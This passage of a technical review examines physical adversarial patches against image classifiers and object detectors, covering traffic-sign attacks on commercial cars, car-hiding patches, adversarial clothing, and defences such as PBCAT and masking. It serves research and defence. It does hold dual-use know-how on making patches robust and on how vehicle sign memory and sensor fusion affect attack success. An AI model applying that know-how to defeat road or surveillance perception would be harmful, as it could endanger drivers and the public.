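- changes to the rest of the scene in the anchor view;
- stray colour or opacity outside the patch area in other views;
- movement of the new blobs away from the surface.

The patch is not optimised again after this point, so the test measures how an existing patch performs in a scene, not how strong an attack could be if the attacker had a 3D model of that scene.

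The result is a map of the conditions in which the attack works, which AdvScene's developers call the operational envelope:

E = {θ : S(θ) = 1}

Here θ is a viewing condition, such as a particular distance, direction and zoom, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds in that condition and 0 if it fails. Two patches can have the same overall success rate but very different envelopes, for example if one works only from within a metre and the other only from the left.

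### How closely the reconstruction matched photographs

The developers checked their method on seven scenes, each with one target. Three of the targets were road signs, and the others were a laptop, a binder, a book and an envelope. They printed each patch, attached it to the object and photographed it from different positions, taking an average of about 305 images per scene. For each photograph, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the reconstruction from the same place. They also made a flat overlay by transforming the patch to match the view and pasting it onto a render of the clean scene.

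An attack succeeded if an image classifier gave the object the wrong label that the attacker had chosen. Overall, this happened in 45.26% of the photographs, 45.96% of the reconstructed views and 51.72% of the overlays. The results by distance and viewing angle vary much more:

| Distance | Angle | Photographs | Reconstruction | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
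| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |

The overlay was least accurate close up at angles beyond 45 degrees, where it gave a success rate of about 60% but the printed patch almost never succeeded. The developers explain that an overlaid patch can still look as if it faces the camera when a real one would be steeply tilted or partly out of sight. They describe their overlay as adjusted to the view, so one with more accurate perspective might do better.

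The printed patches succeeded 66.89% of the time at 1 to 3 metres and beyond 45 degrees, the highest rate in the table, so a steep angle alone does not explain the failure close up. One possible reason for the difference is that the test used only seven objects, and different objects may dominate different rows. Results for each object would show whether the same patch fails at a steep angle close up but works from farther away.

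The reconstruction was least accurate beyond 3 metres, where it overestimated success by 17.5 and 14.6 percentage points. The developers suggest that errors in the reconstruction and in the estimated camera position matter more when the object covers few pixels. The overlay was more accurate at these distances, underestimating success by 10.8 and 11.9 points.

To measure agreement, the developers use

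agreement = 1 − |ASR in renders − ASR in photographs|

This gives 99.30% for the reconstruction overall and 93.54% for the overlay. Both figures overstate accuracy because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If each row of the table counts equally, the average error is 6.3 points for the reconstruction and 19.0 for the overlay. The reconstruction is still clearly better, but its overall error of 0.7 points is misleading about its accuracy at any particular distance.

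Errors can also cancel out within a row. Suppose a patch succeeds in five of ten photographs, and the reconstruction predicts success only in the other five. Both success rates are 50%, so the agreement is 100%, even though every prediction is wrong. The photographs and renders come in matching pairs, so the developers could also have reported how often both images in a pair gave the same result.

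The validation used the same classifier, a vision transformer, to make and test the patches, so it does not show whether the reconstruction can predict transfer to other models. A patch that only just fools a held-out model may fail after a small change in colour or sharpness, so rendering errors could matter more in transfer tests. The validation also did not include a detector.

### Mapping where a patch works

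After the validation, the developers rebuilt 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of objects photographed from many sides, and 28 street scenes with traffic signs from the Waymo driving dataset. They varied nine camera properties, including distance, direction, tilt and zoom. With 91 values for each property and three versions of each view, they produced 2,457 images per scene.

In the CO3D scenes, targeted attacks on three classifiers worked best near the anchor view and weakened sharply as the camera moved away. Attacks that only had to produce a wrong label, or hide the object from a detector, worked over a wider range of views but also weakened with distance from the anchor view. Rotating the camera about its line of sight had little effect because it hardly changes how much of the patch is visible. Zooming in helped until the patch was large enough or the surroundings began to drop out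 of the picture. Larger patches were stronger but still failed at some distances and angles. Round patches did about as well as square ones.

The street scenes gave lopsided maps. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so moving the camera one way may give a better view of the patch, while moving it the other way leaves the sign at a steep angle or out of the frame. The two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, also responded differently to the same views, so a patch that hides a sign from both in one photograph may stop working on them at different points along the road.

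The street results go beyond what the validation covered. A roadside sign is usually more than 3 metres from a car's camera, where the reconstruction was least accurate. The developers say they concentrate on near and medium distances, but in these tests they express distance as a multiple of the distance in the anchor view. Doubling that distance therefore stays close to the validated range if the anchor view is at 2 metres, but not if it is at 15 metres.

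The maps are also incomplete because the developers varied one property at a time, whereas distance and viewing angle often change together with a real camera. A patch that works from the front at twice the original distance, and at 40 degrees at the original distance, may still fail at 40 degrees and twice the distance.

The developers subtract the failure rate for the clean scene, because the model would fail on some views even without the patch. If a detector misses a sign in 30% of the clean images and 50% of the patched ones, the gain is 20 percentage points. This corrects for difficult views but not for the patch covering part of the sign. Testing a plain patch in the same place would show how much of the gain comes from covering the sign. The problem is smaller for targeted attacks, because covering an object rarely produces the exact label an attacker wants.

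### EOT, TV and NPS in rendered scenes

*AdvScene* also compared common techniques for making patches more robust, using targeted attacks on the CO3D scenes and testing every version the same way.

Expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises a patch over many simulated views, was the only technique that greatly widened the range of conditions in which patches worked. Without it, patches almost never worked away from the anchor view. Mild variation in the simulated views helped a little. Strong variation helped a lot, but increasing it further brought no consistent gain.

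Most of the benefit came from geometric changes, such as rotation, scaling and perspective. Used alone, these gave almost the same results across viewing angles as the full set. Blur, noise, image compression and simulated loss of camera resolution did almost nothing on their own, but adding them to the geometric changes made the patches more stable at different distances. This fits the idea that a patch has to work from different viewpoints before resistance to poor image quality can help.

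A stronger total variation (TV) penalty brought small improvements. The non-printability score (NPS) made no consistent difference, which shows that favouring printable colours need not weaken a patch. The developers did not print any patches for this comparison, so it does not show whether favouring those colours helps after printing. Blur and noise gave weak results, but they might be more useful with motion blur, bad weather or the processing inside a real camera, none of which the rendered scenes included.

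### Patches on and around cars

The design that works best in a digital test may not work best after printing. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of hiding a car from above: a patch on the roof and three strips on the ground around the car. The strips have a practical advantage because a driver can park between them without altering the vehicle.

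The team had full access to the detector, a YOLOv3 model further trained on overhead pictures. They tested the printed patches on three cars, filming a side street from the tenth floor of a building and a car park from a drone 60 metres up. For each car, they divided the average objectness score with the patch by the average without it. The table gives these ratios as reductions, alongside results from digital tests of the same designs.

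| Patch and place | Reduction in objectness, digital | Reduction in objectness, printed |
|---|---|---|
| Roof, side street | 71.2% | 66% to 80% in six set-ups |
| Strips, side street | 81.4% | 57% (grey car), 25% (white car) |
| Roof, car park | 87.8% | 79% (blue car), 49% (grey), 25% (white) |

The digital and printed figures use slightly different averages, but on the side street the strips clearly did better than the roof patch digitally and worse after printing. The roof patch lost little of its effect there, whereas the strips lost much of theirs on the white car.

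Only two of the printed comparisons between the designs use the same car, lighting and movement. The roof patch did better in both. It reduced objectness by 75% on the grey car, against 57% for the other design, and by 72% on the white car, against 25%. Location mattered just as much. In sunlight, the roof patch on the white car reduced objectness by 72% in the street but only 25% in the car park, where the team used a different roof patch and filmed from higher up.

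*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, June 2026) adds new digital tests to the comparison. Its physical table consists of the same eleven figures that Du and colleagues reported, with a citation to their work. The physical evidence therefore dates from 2021, and the newer paper does not independently confirm it.

Woo and Lee offer a plausible explanation for the reversal. Strips on the ground work by changing the car's surroundings, so a small error in placement can weaken them. A roof patch moves with the car and stays visible from above. Another possibility is that the roof patch works better because it covers part of the car, which the strips do not. The printed results include no plain or random patches, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

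### When two measures disagree

Woo and Lee also added simulated snow, rain, fog and other changes in the images during optimisation, to see whether the patches would become more robust. They tested three layouts: a roof patch, strips around the car and strips on two sides only. These are the results on images without simulated weather:

| Patch | Weather in optimisation | mAP | Reduction in objectness |
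|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.22% | – |
| Roof, random pattern | – | 20.01% | 29.06% |
| Roof | No | 5.98% | 72.59% |
| Roof | Yes | 4.10% | 53.76% |
| Around the car, random pattern | – | 27.28% | 20.65% |
| Around the car | No | 7.46% | 85.51% |
| Around the car | Yes | 4.93% | 79.37% |
| Two sides, random pattern | – | 39.65% | 15.66% |
| Two sides | No | 10.85% | 67.43% |
| Two sides | Yes | 5.54% | 66.46% |

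Woo and Lee conclude from the reduction in objectness that adding weather does not help and may even weaken the patches. Measured by mAP, however, it makes every patch stronger. The two measures also conflict for all three layouts on test images with simulated weather, so they conflict in all six comparisons.

The average reduction in objectness and the change in mAP can disagree because mAP depends on how the scores of correct boxes rank against those of false ones. If a patch halves every score in the test, the average reduction in objectness is 50%, but the ranking and the mAP stay the same. A patch that creates confident false boxes can lower mAP without changing the scores of the real cars. The results do not show which effects caused the disagreement here.

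The ranking of layouts also depends on the measure. In the digital test, strips around the car reduced objectness most, but roof patches gave the lowest mAP. If that test is scored by mAP, the roof patch leads there too, and the ranking no longer reverses after printing.

A more useful measure for someone running a detector would be the share of cars it still reports at the confidence threshold in use. Du and colleagues calculated a version of this for their printed patches by dividing the detection rate with the patch by the rate without it at a range of thresholds. However, they had already rejected weather in the optimisation because of its effect on objectness, and they printed only patches made without it, so we still don't know whether including weather would have helped outdoors.

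The covering itself can cause much of the loss of accuracy, even with a random pattern. On the roof, a random pattern lowered mAP from 56.22% to 20.01%, while the optimised patch made without weather lowered it to 5.98%. The drop from the random pattern was therefore 72% as large as the drop from the optimised patch. Woo and Lee attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to the optimised patterns, which fits the objectness results but not the mAP results.

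They also found that the TV penalty had a much larger effect than it did in *AdvScene*. Strips made with simulated weather reduced objectness by 33.18% without the penalty, 80.79% with a moderate one and 47.19% with the strongest. Woo and Lee argue that the reduction shrank at the strongest setting because too much smoothing removes the fine detail the attack needs. That does not explain why patches with no smoothing did worst. One possible reason is that their fine detail vanishes at the small size of a car seen from above.

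### Cardboard figures and a screen

A laboratory test can keep a real camera while removing many of the differences between outdoor trials. Bagley and colleagues designed the protocol for their tests of cluster patches, published in November 2025, to do this. In a room with controlled lighting, a digital screen in front of a life-sized cardboard figure shows one patch after another, so nobody has to print the patches, hold them in the same place or repeat a pose.

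The team used six figures, a range of distances, and viewing angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down. For each frame, they recorded the detector's highest score, then averaged these scores for each patch. They repeated the measurements with a blank black screen and with random noise.

These baselines are necessary because the detector becomes less certain with distance even without a patch. Suppose the score with a blank screen is 0.9 at 2 metres and 0.6 at 9 metres, while the score with a patch is 0.5 at both distances. The patch lowers the score by 0.4 at 2 metres but by only 0.1 at 9 metres, a difference that the patched scores alone would not show.

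In a controlled room, Bagley and colleagues found that patches only roughly followed the pattern they expected, which was to work best from directly in front and weaken steadily towards the sides. Scores jumped sharply at some positions, and some patches still worked at extreme angles. A test at one or two positions could therefore give a misleading result even if the tester controls everything else.

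The team also tried two patches on real people, who moved and turned in front of the camera. Both patches failed in most positions. The volunteers could only roughly repeat their movements for the second patch, so the two patches cannot be compared frame by frame. The cardboard figures avoid this problem, but they are flat and rigid. Turning one to the side makes it look narrower without revealing the side of a body, and its arms never move across the patch.

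Printed paper and cloth reflect the light in the room, whereas a screen produces its own and can stay bright in a dim room. Bagley and colleagues dropped the NPS penalty because a screen is not limited to printable colours. A screen also does not fold or stretch like a shirt, and the team left those effects for future work. Printing some of the patches and placing them at the same positions in the same room would show how much these differences change the ranking.

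## What happens in complete commercial systems

Most patch experiments measure the detector's output on single images. In a product, other software uses that output to determine the response, usually after combining many frames and sometimes other sources of information. A patch's success rate against the detector may therefore overstate or understate its effect on the product.

### What surrounds the detector

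A tracker links boxes in successive frames that probably show the same object. It typically waits for a few detections before starting a track, then keeps the track for a short time if detections stop. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, put this time at three seconds or less. At 20 frames a second, a patch may have to hide an object for 60 frames in a row before the tracker drops it. Hiding an object from the start is easier because the tracker has no existing track to keep.

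A vehicle may also have radar, which measures distance regardless of the printed pattern, or a map that lists speed limits. How much these help depends on how the software combines them with the camera. If a car brakes when either the camera or the radar reports an obstacle, a patch that only hides the obstacle from the camera won't prevent braking. If the car brakes only when both report an obstacle, the same patch will prevent it. A patch that makes the camera report a false obstacle causes braking under the first rule but not under the second.

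Human review has a similar weakness. A guard watching live video will notice someone in a loudly patterned shirt, but many systems show staff only the clips in which the software found something, so the reviewer never sees a person the detector misses. An alarm that needs only one detection is also harder to evade than one that needs a person to stay in view for ten seconds.

### Three published attacks on four cars

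Many cars read road signs with a camera behind the windscreen and show them to the driver. Researchers had tried printed attacks on these systems in two earlier papers, each covering a single vehicle model. Wang and colleagues tested four recent models from best-selling brands in the United States.

Wang and colleagues chose the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP2, by Eykholt's team, and two later methods, SIB and FTE. None had public code, so Wang's group rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. They made each attack on two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Not every car recognised both signs, which left five pairs of car and sign, and 30 combinations of attack, surrogate and pair.

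The team drove past the sign three times for each combination. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the papers that introduced the attacks reported an average transfer success rate of 51.6%. Both successes involved the same car and the same type of sign. The original papers had reported transfer rates of 18.9% and 46.1% for the two attacks that worked. The third attack, with a reported rate of 89.8%, failed in every run, although its developers had fooled a commercial car with it.

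Three runs are weak evidence about any one combination. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, and three failures with a rate as high as 71%. The 84 failed runs together are much stronger evidence. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of all 84 failing would be about 1%.

Poor transfer explains only part of the fall from 51.6% to 6.67%, because the original papers mostly counted individual frames and Wang and colleagues counted whole drives. The slow test speed may also have lowered the patches' success rate. The cars approached at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, so the sign was ahead of the camera for around 22 seconds, compared with less than four at 30 mph. This gave each car roughly six times as many frames in which to find the sign.

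Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because they add up the sales of whole brands, including one they did not test, as if every model of a brand had the same system.

### Signs that a car remembers

One reason for the failures may be a form of memory that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, then hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the spot. Three of the four cars responded in every trial as if the sign were still there. A tracker would have dropped the sign long before then, so these cars apparently store its type and position until they have passed it.

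To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to prevent every detection that could put the sign into memory. Suppose the detector misses the sign in 95% of frames, a rate that would look excellent in most papers. If the approach lasts 30 frames, the frames are independent and one detection is enough, the chance of missing the sign throughout is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

The car therefore finds the sign on about four drives out of five.

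Frames a fraction of a second apart are not independent, though, because they show nearly the same view in the same light. A patch that works in one will probably work in the next. If the 30 frames behaved like six independent groups of five identical frames, the chance of hiding the sign in every frame would be 0.95⁶, or 74%. If all 30 always gave the same result, it would be 95%.

An uneven miss rate has the opposite effect, because one weak stretch of road can defeat an attack that works almost everywhere else. A patch that always works in 28 frames but only a quarter of the time in the other two also averages 95%. If the frames are independent, it hides the sign in every frame on only 0.25² of drives, or about 6%.

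The result also depends on how much evidence the car needs before it stores a sign. If the car required two detections in a row, the original patch, which hides the sign in a steady 95% of frames, would hide it on about 93% of drives instead of 21%. Wang and colleagues found that one second of exposure was enough for the cars to store a sign, but that is about 20 frames, and they could not tell how many of them the cars used.

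Sign memory cannot explain all the failures, because every attack also failed on the car without it, and both successes were on a car with it. Weak transfer to an unfamiliar model probably accounts for much of the rest. Maps do not explain the failures, since the team put the signs up temporarily where no map would show any.

### From frames to whole drives

Few researchers can borrow four cars, so Wang and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the effect of memory from ordinary detector tests. They divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If f₁ is the share of frames in which a hiding attack succeeds in the first stretch, and a₁ the same share for an attack that makes a false sign appear, the estimated success rates for the whole drive are

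hiding = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

appearing = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − a_m)

A hiding attack has to work in every stretch, while a false sign has to register in only one. With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, the estimated overall success rate is 3% for a hiding attack and 97% for a false sign.

The researchers printed the three hiding attacks for stop signs and measured them outdoors on open detectors, at distances from 30 metres down to zero. The transfer results are averages over six detectors.

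| Attack | Access to the detector | Average over frames | Estimate for the whole drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | White-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | White-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | White-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| RP2 | Transfer | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | Transfer | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | Transfer | 35.7% | 11.0% |

With full access to the detector, RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The average of 56.8% does not show this difference, but the difference is why the estimate for the whole drive is low.

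RP2 and FTE have higher whole-drive estimates in the transfer tests than with full access, although their averages over frames are lower. A few easily fooled detectors could explain this. If a patch always hid the sign from one detector in six and never from the other five, the average over frames and the whole-drive estimate would both be 17%.

Attacks can also rank differently when success is measured over a whole drive instead of by frame. On the detector it was made for, the hiding version of SIB succeeded in about three times as many frames as the appearing version. Over the whole drive, however, its estimated success rate was 45.1%, compared with 87.6% for the appearing version. In the transfer tests, the whole-drive estimates were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing. Another appearing attack already had a whole-drive estimate of 98.2%, so a refinement that raised its frame average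 from below 70% to above 80% made little difference.

These estimates are rough, mainly because nobody outside the manufacturers knows how quickly a car stores a sign. At 30 mph, a 30-metre approach contains about 4.5 stretches if storing takes half a second, and about 45 if it takes a single frame. An attack with a 90% chance of success in each stretch would hide the sign on 62% of drives in the first case and 1% in the second. Wang and colleagues average over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second and three speeds, so their single figure combines widely different possibilities. Multiplying the rates also assumes that the stretches are independent, so the estimates for hiding may be too low.

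The figures for appearing attacks also depend on the assumption that a brief false detection would be enough. The memory experiment does not establish this, because it used real signs shown for at least a second.

The measure counts a hiding attack as a failure if the stop sign appears on the display before the car passes it, even if the car detects the sign too late to stop. At 30 mph, for example, a car that first detects the sign from 10 metres away reaches it in three quarters of a second. Counting only detections that leave enough distance to brake would raise the scores of hiding attacks, particularly those that work from far away but fail close up.

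Attacks that make a system mistake one sign for another raise a different question, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether the system keeps its first reading or replaces it with later ones. If it keeps the first, the attack has to work from a distance, but if later readings replace it, success depends on what the system reads in the last few metres before a speed limit sign.

### noRecognition

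Surveillance cameras have received more publicity but no comparable study. In August 2026, security researcher Bill Swearingen presented noRecognition, a project that generates patterns for clothes and vehicles, at the Def Con conference in Las Vegas. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that the patterns can defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried. It also describes a test in which a wrapped car drove past a licence-plate camera made by Flock, a US company. Success against the open-source algorithms would not show that the patterns work against Flock's camera, which would need separate evidence.

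All 11 models were defeated, but not necessarily by the same pattern. In Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen said that "beating a single model is a solved problem for me" and that he was still looking for one pattern that works across many. This fits the research on transfer. He had run 31.7 million digital tests by then, so the best patterns need to be tested again on new images.

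The models also do different jobs. *DarkCogswell* (hamradio.my, 2026), a second-hand summary of the project's research on an amateur radio site, lists five models that find people, four that find faces and two that match faces to identities. The two matching models can "fail" while still finding the face. According to both this summary and rawveg's blog essay *The Camouflage Hoodie* (2026), Swearingen also extracted a model from camera hardware, so the 11 models may not all be open.

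The summary reports that, in digital simulation, the extracted model failed to detect people wearing full-coverage patterned clothing in 148 of 240 trials (61.7%). None of these people had been used to make the pattern. The effect is substantial, but the model still found the person in the other 92 trials. At the same miss rate, the chance of escaping detection in five independent camera views would be about 9%. The project compares its patterns with plain black clothing, which is good practice, but the summary gives no black-clothing result for this model.

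There is much less evidence for the deployed camera. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026) reports that the camera recorded the car but apparently did not classify it as one. It calls the demonstration a single test and notes that Donut Media, the car channel that presented it, had not yet released its video. Swearingen told TechCrunch that the test had proved the pattern effective.

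One drive cannot prove that the optimised pattern made the camera miss the car. A camera may sometimes miss an ordinary car, and an unusual paint job could confuse it without any optimisation. A convincing test would alternate between the patterned wrap, a plain wrap and no wrap over many passes, and publish the camera's log for each pass. The logs would also show what else the system recorded. Flock's cameras read number plates and, according to Carscoops, the company says they can also identify a vehicle by its make, colour, damage and other details. Carscoops does not report whether the camera read the plate, which would have left the car traceable.

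Outsiders have little evidence for checking the claim. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) finds the project's literature light on technical detail. Neither Jalopnik's coverage nor Carscoops's includes a response from Flock or an independent test. Fast Company reports that the project keeps its strongest patterns offline so that camera operators cannot train on them. This is understandable given the project's aim, but it also prevents other researchers from repeating the tests. An independent laboratory could examine the patterns in confidence.

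According to rawveg, a crowdfunding campaign for the clothes had drawn $194,103 in pledges from 1,138 backers by 4 September, against a goal of $5,000. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, warned about such products in general the day before the Def Con demonstration. He sees no reason to trust them without serious testing. Even a tested pattern may stop working when the software changes, he points out, and a buyer has no way of noticing when this happens.

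Clothing that hides a body from a person detector may still leave the face visible. The notes to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, an interview with Swearingen, treat person detection and face recognition as different problems. *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) compared disguises tested in real life with attacks from computing research, and found that digital attacks work well but do not capture the complexity of live face recognition.

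### Simon Weckert's shirt

The artist Simon Weckert makes a narrower claim for his patterned shirt. *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026) describes Koebler standing in front of Weckert's own camera, which was running a YOLO detector. The box labelled "person" disappeared when Koebler held up the shirt and came back when he took it away.

The box's return is a simple check that the detector was working, but it does not show whether the box disappeared because of the pattern or because the shirt covered the body. Koebler describes no trial with an ordinary shirt. Weckert had also optimised the pattern against YOLO, so the demonstration shows that a white-box attack still worked after printing, at close range and with the shirt held up instead of worn.

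Weckert made the shirt in response to new police cameras in Berlin. The police have not said which software they use, and he told Koebler that he could not say for certain that the shirt works on the cameras. He plans a new pattern for every new version of YOLO, which suggests that he expects each pattern to work only for a short time.

### Disclosure and testing in public

Responsible disclosure means telling a manufacturer about a weakness privately and giving it a chance to respond before publishing details. Wang and colleagues informed the makers of all four cars, including those that resisted every attack, and agreed not to reveal which car gave which result. As a result, drivers cannot find out whether their own car is affected, and other researchers cannot check whether a later update fixed the problem.

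noRecognition and Weckert have a different aim. They regard the cameras themselves as the harm, so a manufacturer's fix would defeat their purpose. Whatever one thinks of that, it leaves the public with demonstrations in place of test reports.

Testing an altered sign on a public road would put others at risk, because the sign affects every vehicle that passes. Wang and colleagues therefore worked on the empty roof of a car park, kept the altered signs out of sight of public roads, and drove at the car park's limit of 5 mph. Because of these precautions, the study cannot show what happens in traffic or at normal speed.

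Testers can use their own surveillance camera or ask an operator for permission to use one. Either way, they get a record of what the software detected, which a passer-by would not have.

Testing time also limits the evidence. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car to do three runs with each of 14 signs, because they had to circle back after every pass and change the signs by hand. They estimate that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours, and that the sunlight would change enough in that time to affect the results. An indoor track would keep the light constant, but they knew of no earlier study of driving systems that had used one, and they doubted that it would represent outdoor conditions.

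## Defences and how transferred patches fare against them

A patch made on an open surrogate is usually optimised against a model with no defence. If the target has a defence, the patch has to survive both the defence and the change of model. Most published defences work fairly well against such patches. Many work much worse against an adaptive attack, in which an evaluator who knows the defence optimises the patch against the whole defended system.

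### Training on patched images

Adversarial training hardens a model by reversing the optimisation loop that makes a patch. At each step, software first changes the training images to raise the detector's loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images:

minimise over θ: E[max over δ: L(f(x + δ; θ), y)]

Here θ stands for the weights of the detector f, x is an image, y is the list of correct boxes and δ is the change to the image. The method assumes that the changes used in training resemble those in later attacks.

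In most research on adversarial training, δ can change every pixel, but only slightly, for example by 4 of the 255 brightness levels. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, point out that a model trained against one kind of change often performs poorly against another, such as a patch.

Training on patches instead is difficult. If the patch is always at the same place in a person's bounding box, the detector can learn to detect people by detecting the patch. Searching for the most harmful position avoids this but is slow. One method designed for classifiers would need n × k × (1 + t) passes through a detector per update, where n is the number of objects, k the number of optimisation steps and t the number of positions tried. With ten objects, ten steps and five positions, that is 600 passes. Larger patches also hide so much of the object that the detector has little left to learn from.

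PBCAT combines small patches with a faint change to the whole image:

1. The software chooses a random position near the centre of an object's box and, for half of the objects, places a square patch there.
2. It divides the patch into 64 smaller squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where a change affects the loss most.
3. It adds a faint change, of at most 4 brightness levels, to every pixel of the image.
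4. It uses a single backward pass to update both the weights and the changes.

The faint change covers every place where a later attack might appear but leaves the objects recognisable. Even the patches are fairly mild, since their pixels can change by at most 64 levels.

### How well PBCAT works

Li and colleagues trained three detectors on COCO: Faster R-CNN, the single-pass detector FCOS and the transformer-based DN-DETR. They then ran three attacks on each detector, with full access to its weights. The first was the 2019 patch method by Thys and colleagues. The other two, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, cover a person's clothes with a pattern that was not in the detectors' training data. The table gives average precision for detecting people, so higher values mean a better defence.

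| Detector | Training | Thys and colleagues | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | Faint changes only | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FCOS | Faint changes only | 29.9% | 30.1% | 17.7% |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
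| DN-DETR | Faint changes only | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3% | 16.8% | 56.8% |

PBCAT gave the best result in every column, and its gains against clothing are impressive because its training included nothing similar. But the benefit is uneven, and on FCOS PBCAT gained only 4.1 points over ordinary training. The paper stresses a lead of 28.1 points over training with faint changes, but that training had made the detector worse against patches than ordinary training did.

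The result depends on both ingredients. Faster R-CNN trained only on patches scored 35.4% against the 2019 method, slightly below the undefended detector. Adding the faint change raised this to 72.8%, and selecting squares by gradient raised it to 77.6%. Keeping a random half of the squares gave 59.0%.

The method is also sensitive to the share of squares it keeps. Keeping 30% lowered the score to 51.3%, and keeping 70% lowered it to 63.0%. Li and colleagues compared these settings on the same attacks they use for their main results, so those results may be a little optimistic.

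PBCAT reduces accuracy on clean images only slightly, if at all. On the INRIA photographs, average precision fell from 96.2% to 95.4%, and on rendered street scenes it rose from 86.4% to 92.5%. The main drawback is longer training. According to an appendix to *PBCAT*, Faster R-CNN took 44 hours to train on eight graphics processors, compared with 34 hours when training used faint changes only. Once trained, the detector runs as fast as before, because only its weights differ.

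Li and colleagues did not test PBCAT on current YOLO models, which is the largest gap in the evidence. The method starts from an image encoder already hardened on a large collection of photographs, and they found no such encoder for these models, though they expect the method to work on them. The physical evidence is also thin. In four videos of people in patterned clothing, the hardened Faster R-CNN detected the wearers in most frames, but the paper gives no rates.

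### Finding and masking the patch

Another family of defences cleans the image before it reaches the detector, without changing the detector itself. A separate program marks the pixels that look like a patch, then covers or smooths them.

These defences rely on a patch looking different from the rest of the scene. LGS detects abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and Jedi detects areas with unusually dense information. SAC and NAPGuard are trained on examples of patches. NutNet uses a generative model to separate patches from ordinary image content.

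Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. Without a defence, the patches left an average precision of 30.7% for people. These were the results for four of the defences:

| Defence | Average | Worst case | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% | 71 ms |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% | about 30 s |
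| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% | 459 ms |
| SAC | 60.9% | 20.6% | 44 ms |

PAD is far too slow for live video. NutNet can process about 14 images a second, which may be enough for a surveillance camera but is slow for a car.

Defences that locate patches more accurately do not always prevent more attacks. NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, but NutNet, which was only average, prevented more attacks. Covering part of a patch may be enough to disable it, but a mask that also covers the wearer hides that person from the detector. PAD had this problem in photographs of real scenes, where it often mistook people for patches and did worse than defences it had outperformed in digital tests.

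This family of defences is known to be weak against natural-looking patches. Against one such patch, SAC left average precision unchanged at 73.5%, and another defence lowered it by six points. Many researchers had attributed this weakness to the patches' lack of fine, harsh detail. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking patches and others, and argue that the defences fail because natural-looking patches look unlike the ones they were trained on.

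Defences showed smaller gains against natural-looking patches partly because those patches did much less damage to begin with. NAPGuard gained 42.6 points against T-SEA and only 7.8 against one natural-looking patch, but the final scores were similar, at 79.2% and 81.3%.

### A guarantee from masks

Certified defences come with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) gives such a proof for ordinary image classifiers, using a simple masking argument.

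Imagine an image that is a single row of six pixels, and a patch two pixels wide. Three masks, each three pixels wide, are enough to hide the patch wherever it is:

- mask A covers pixels 1 to 3;
- mask B covers pixels 3 to 5;
- mask C covers pixels 4 to 6.

If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide.

Suppose the image shows a stop sign, and a patch on the first two pixels makes the classifier output "speed limit". Only mask A hides the whole patch. The classifier outputs "stop" with mask A but may still output "speed limit" with both B and C, in which case a simple majority vote would fail.

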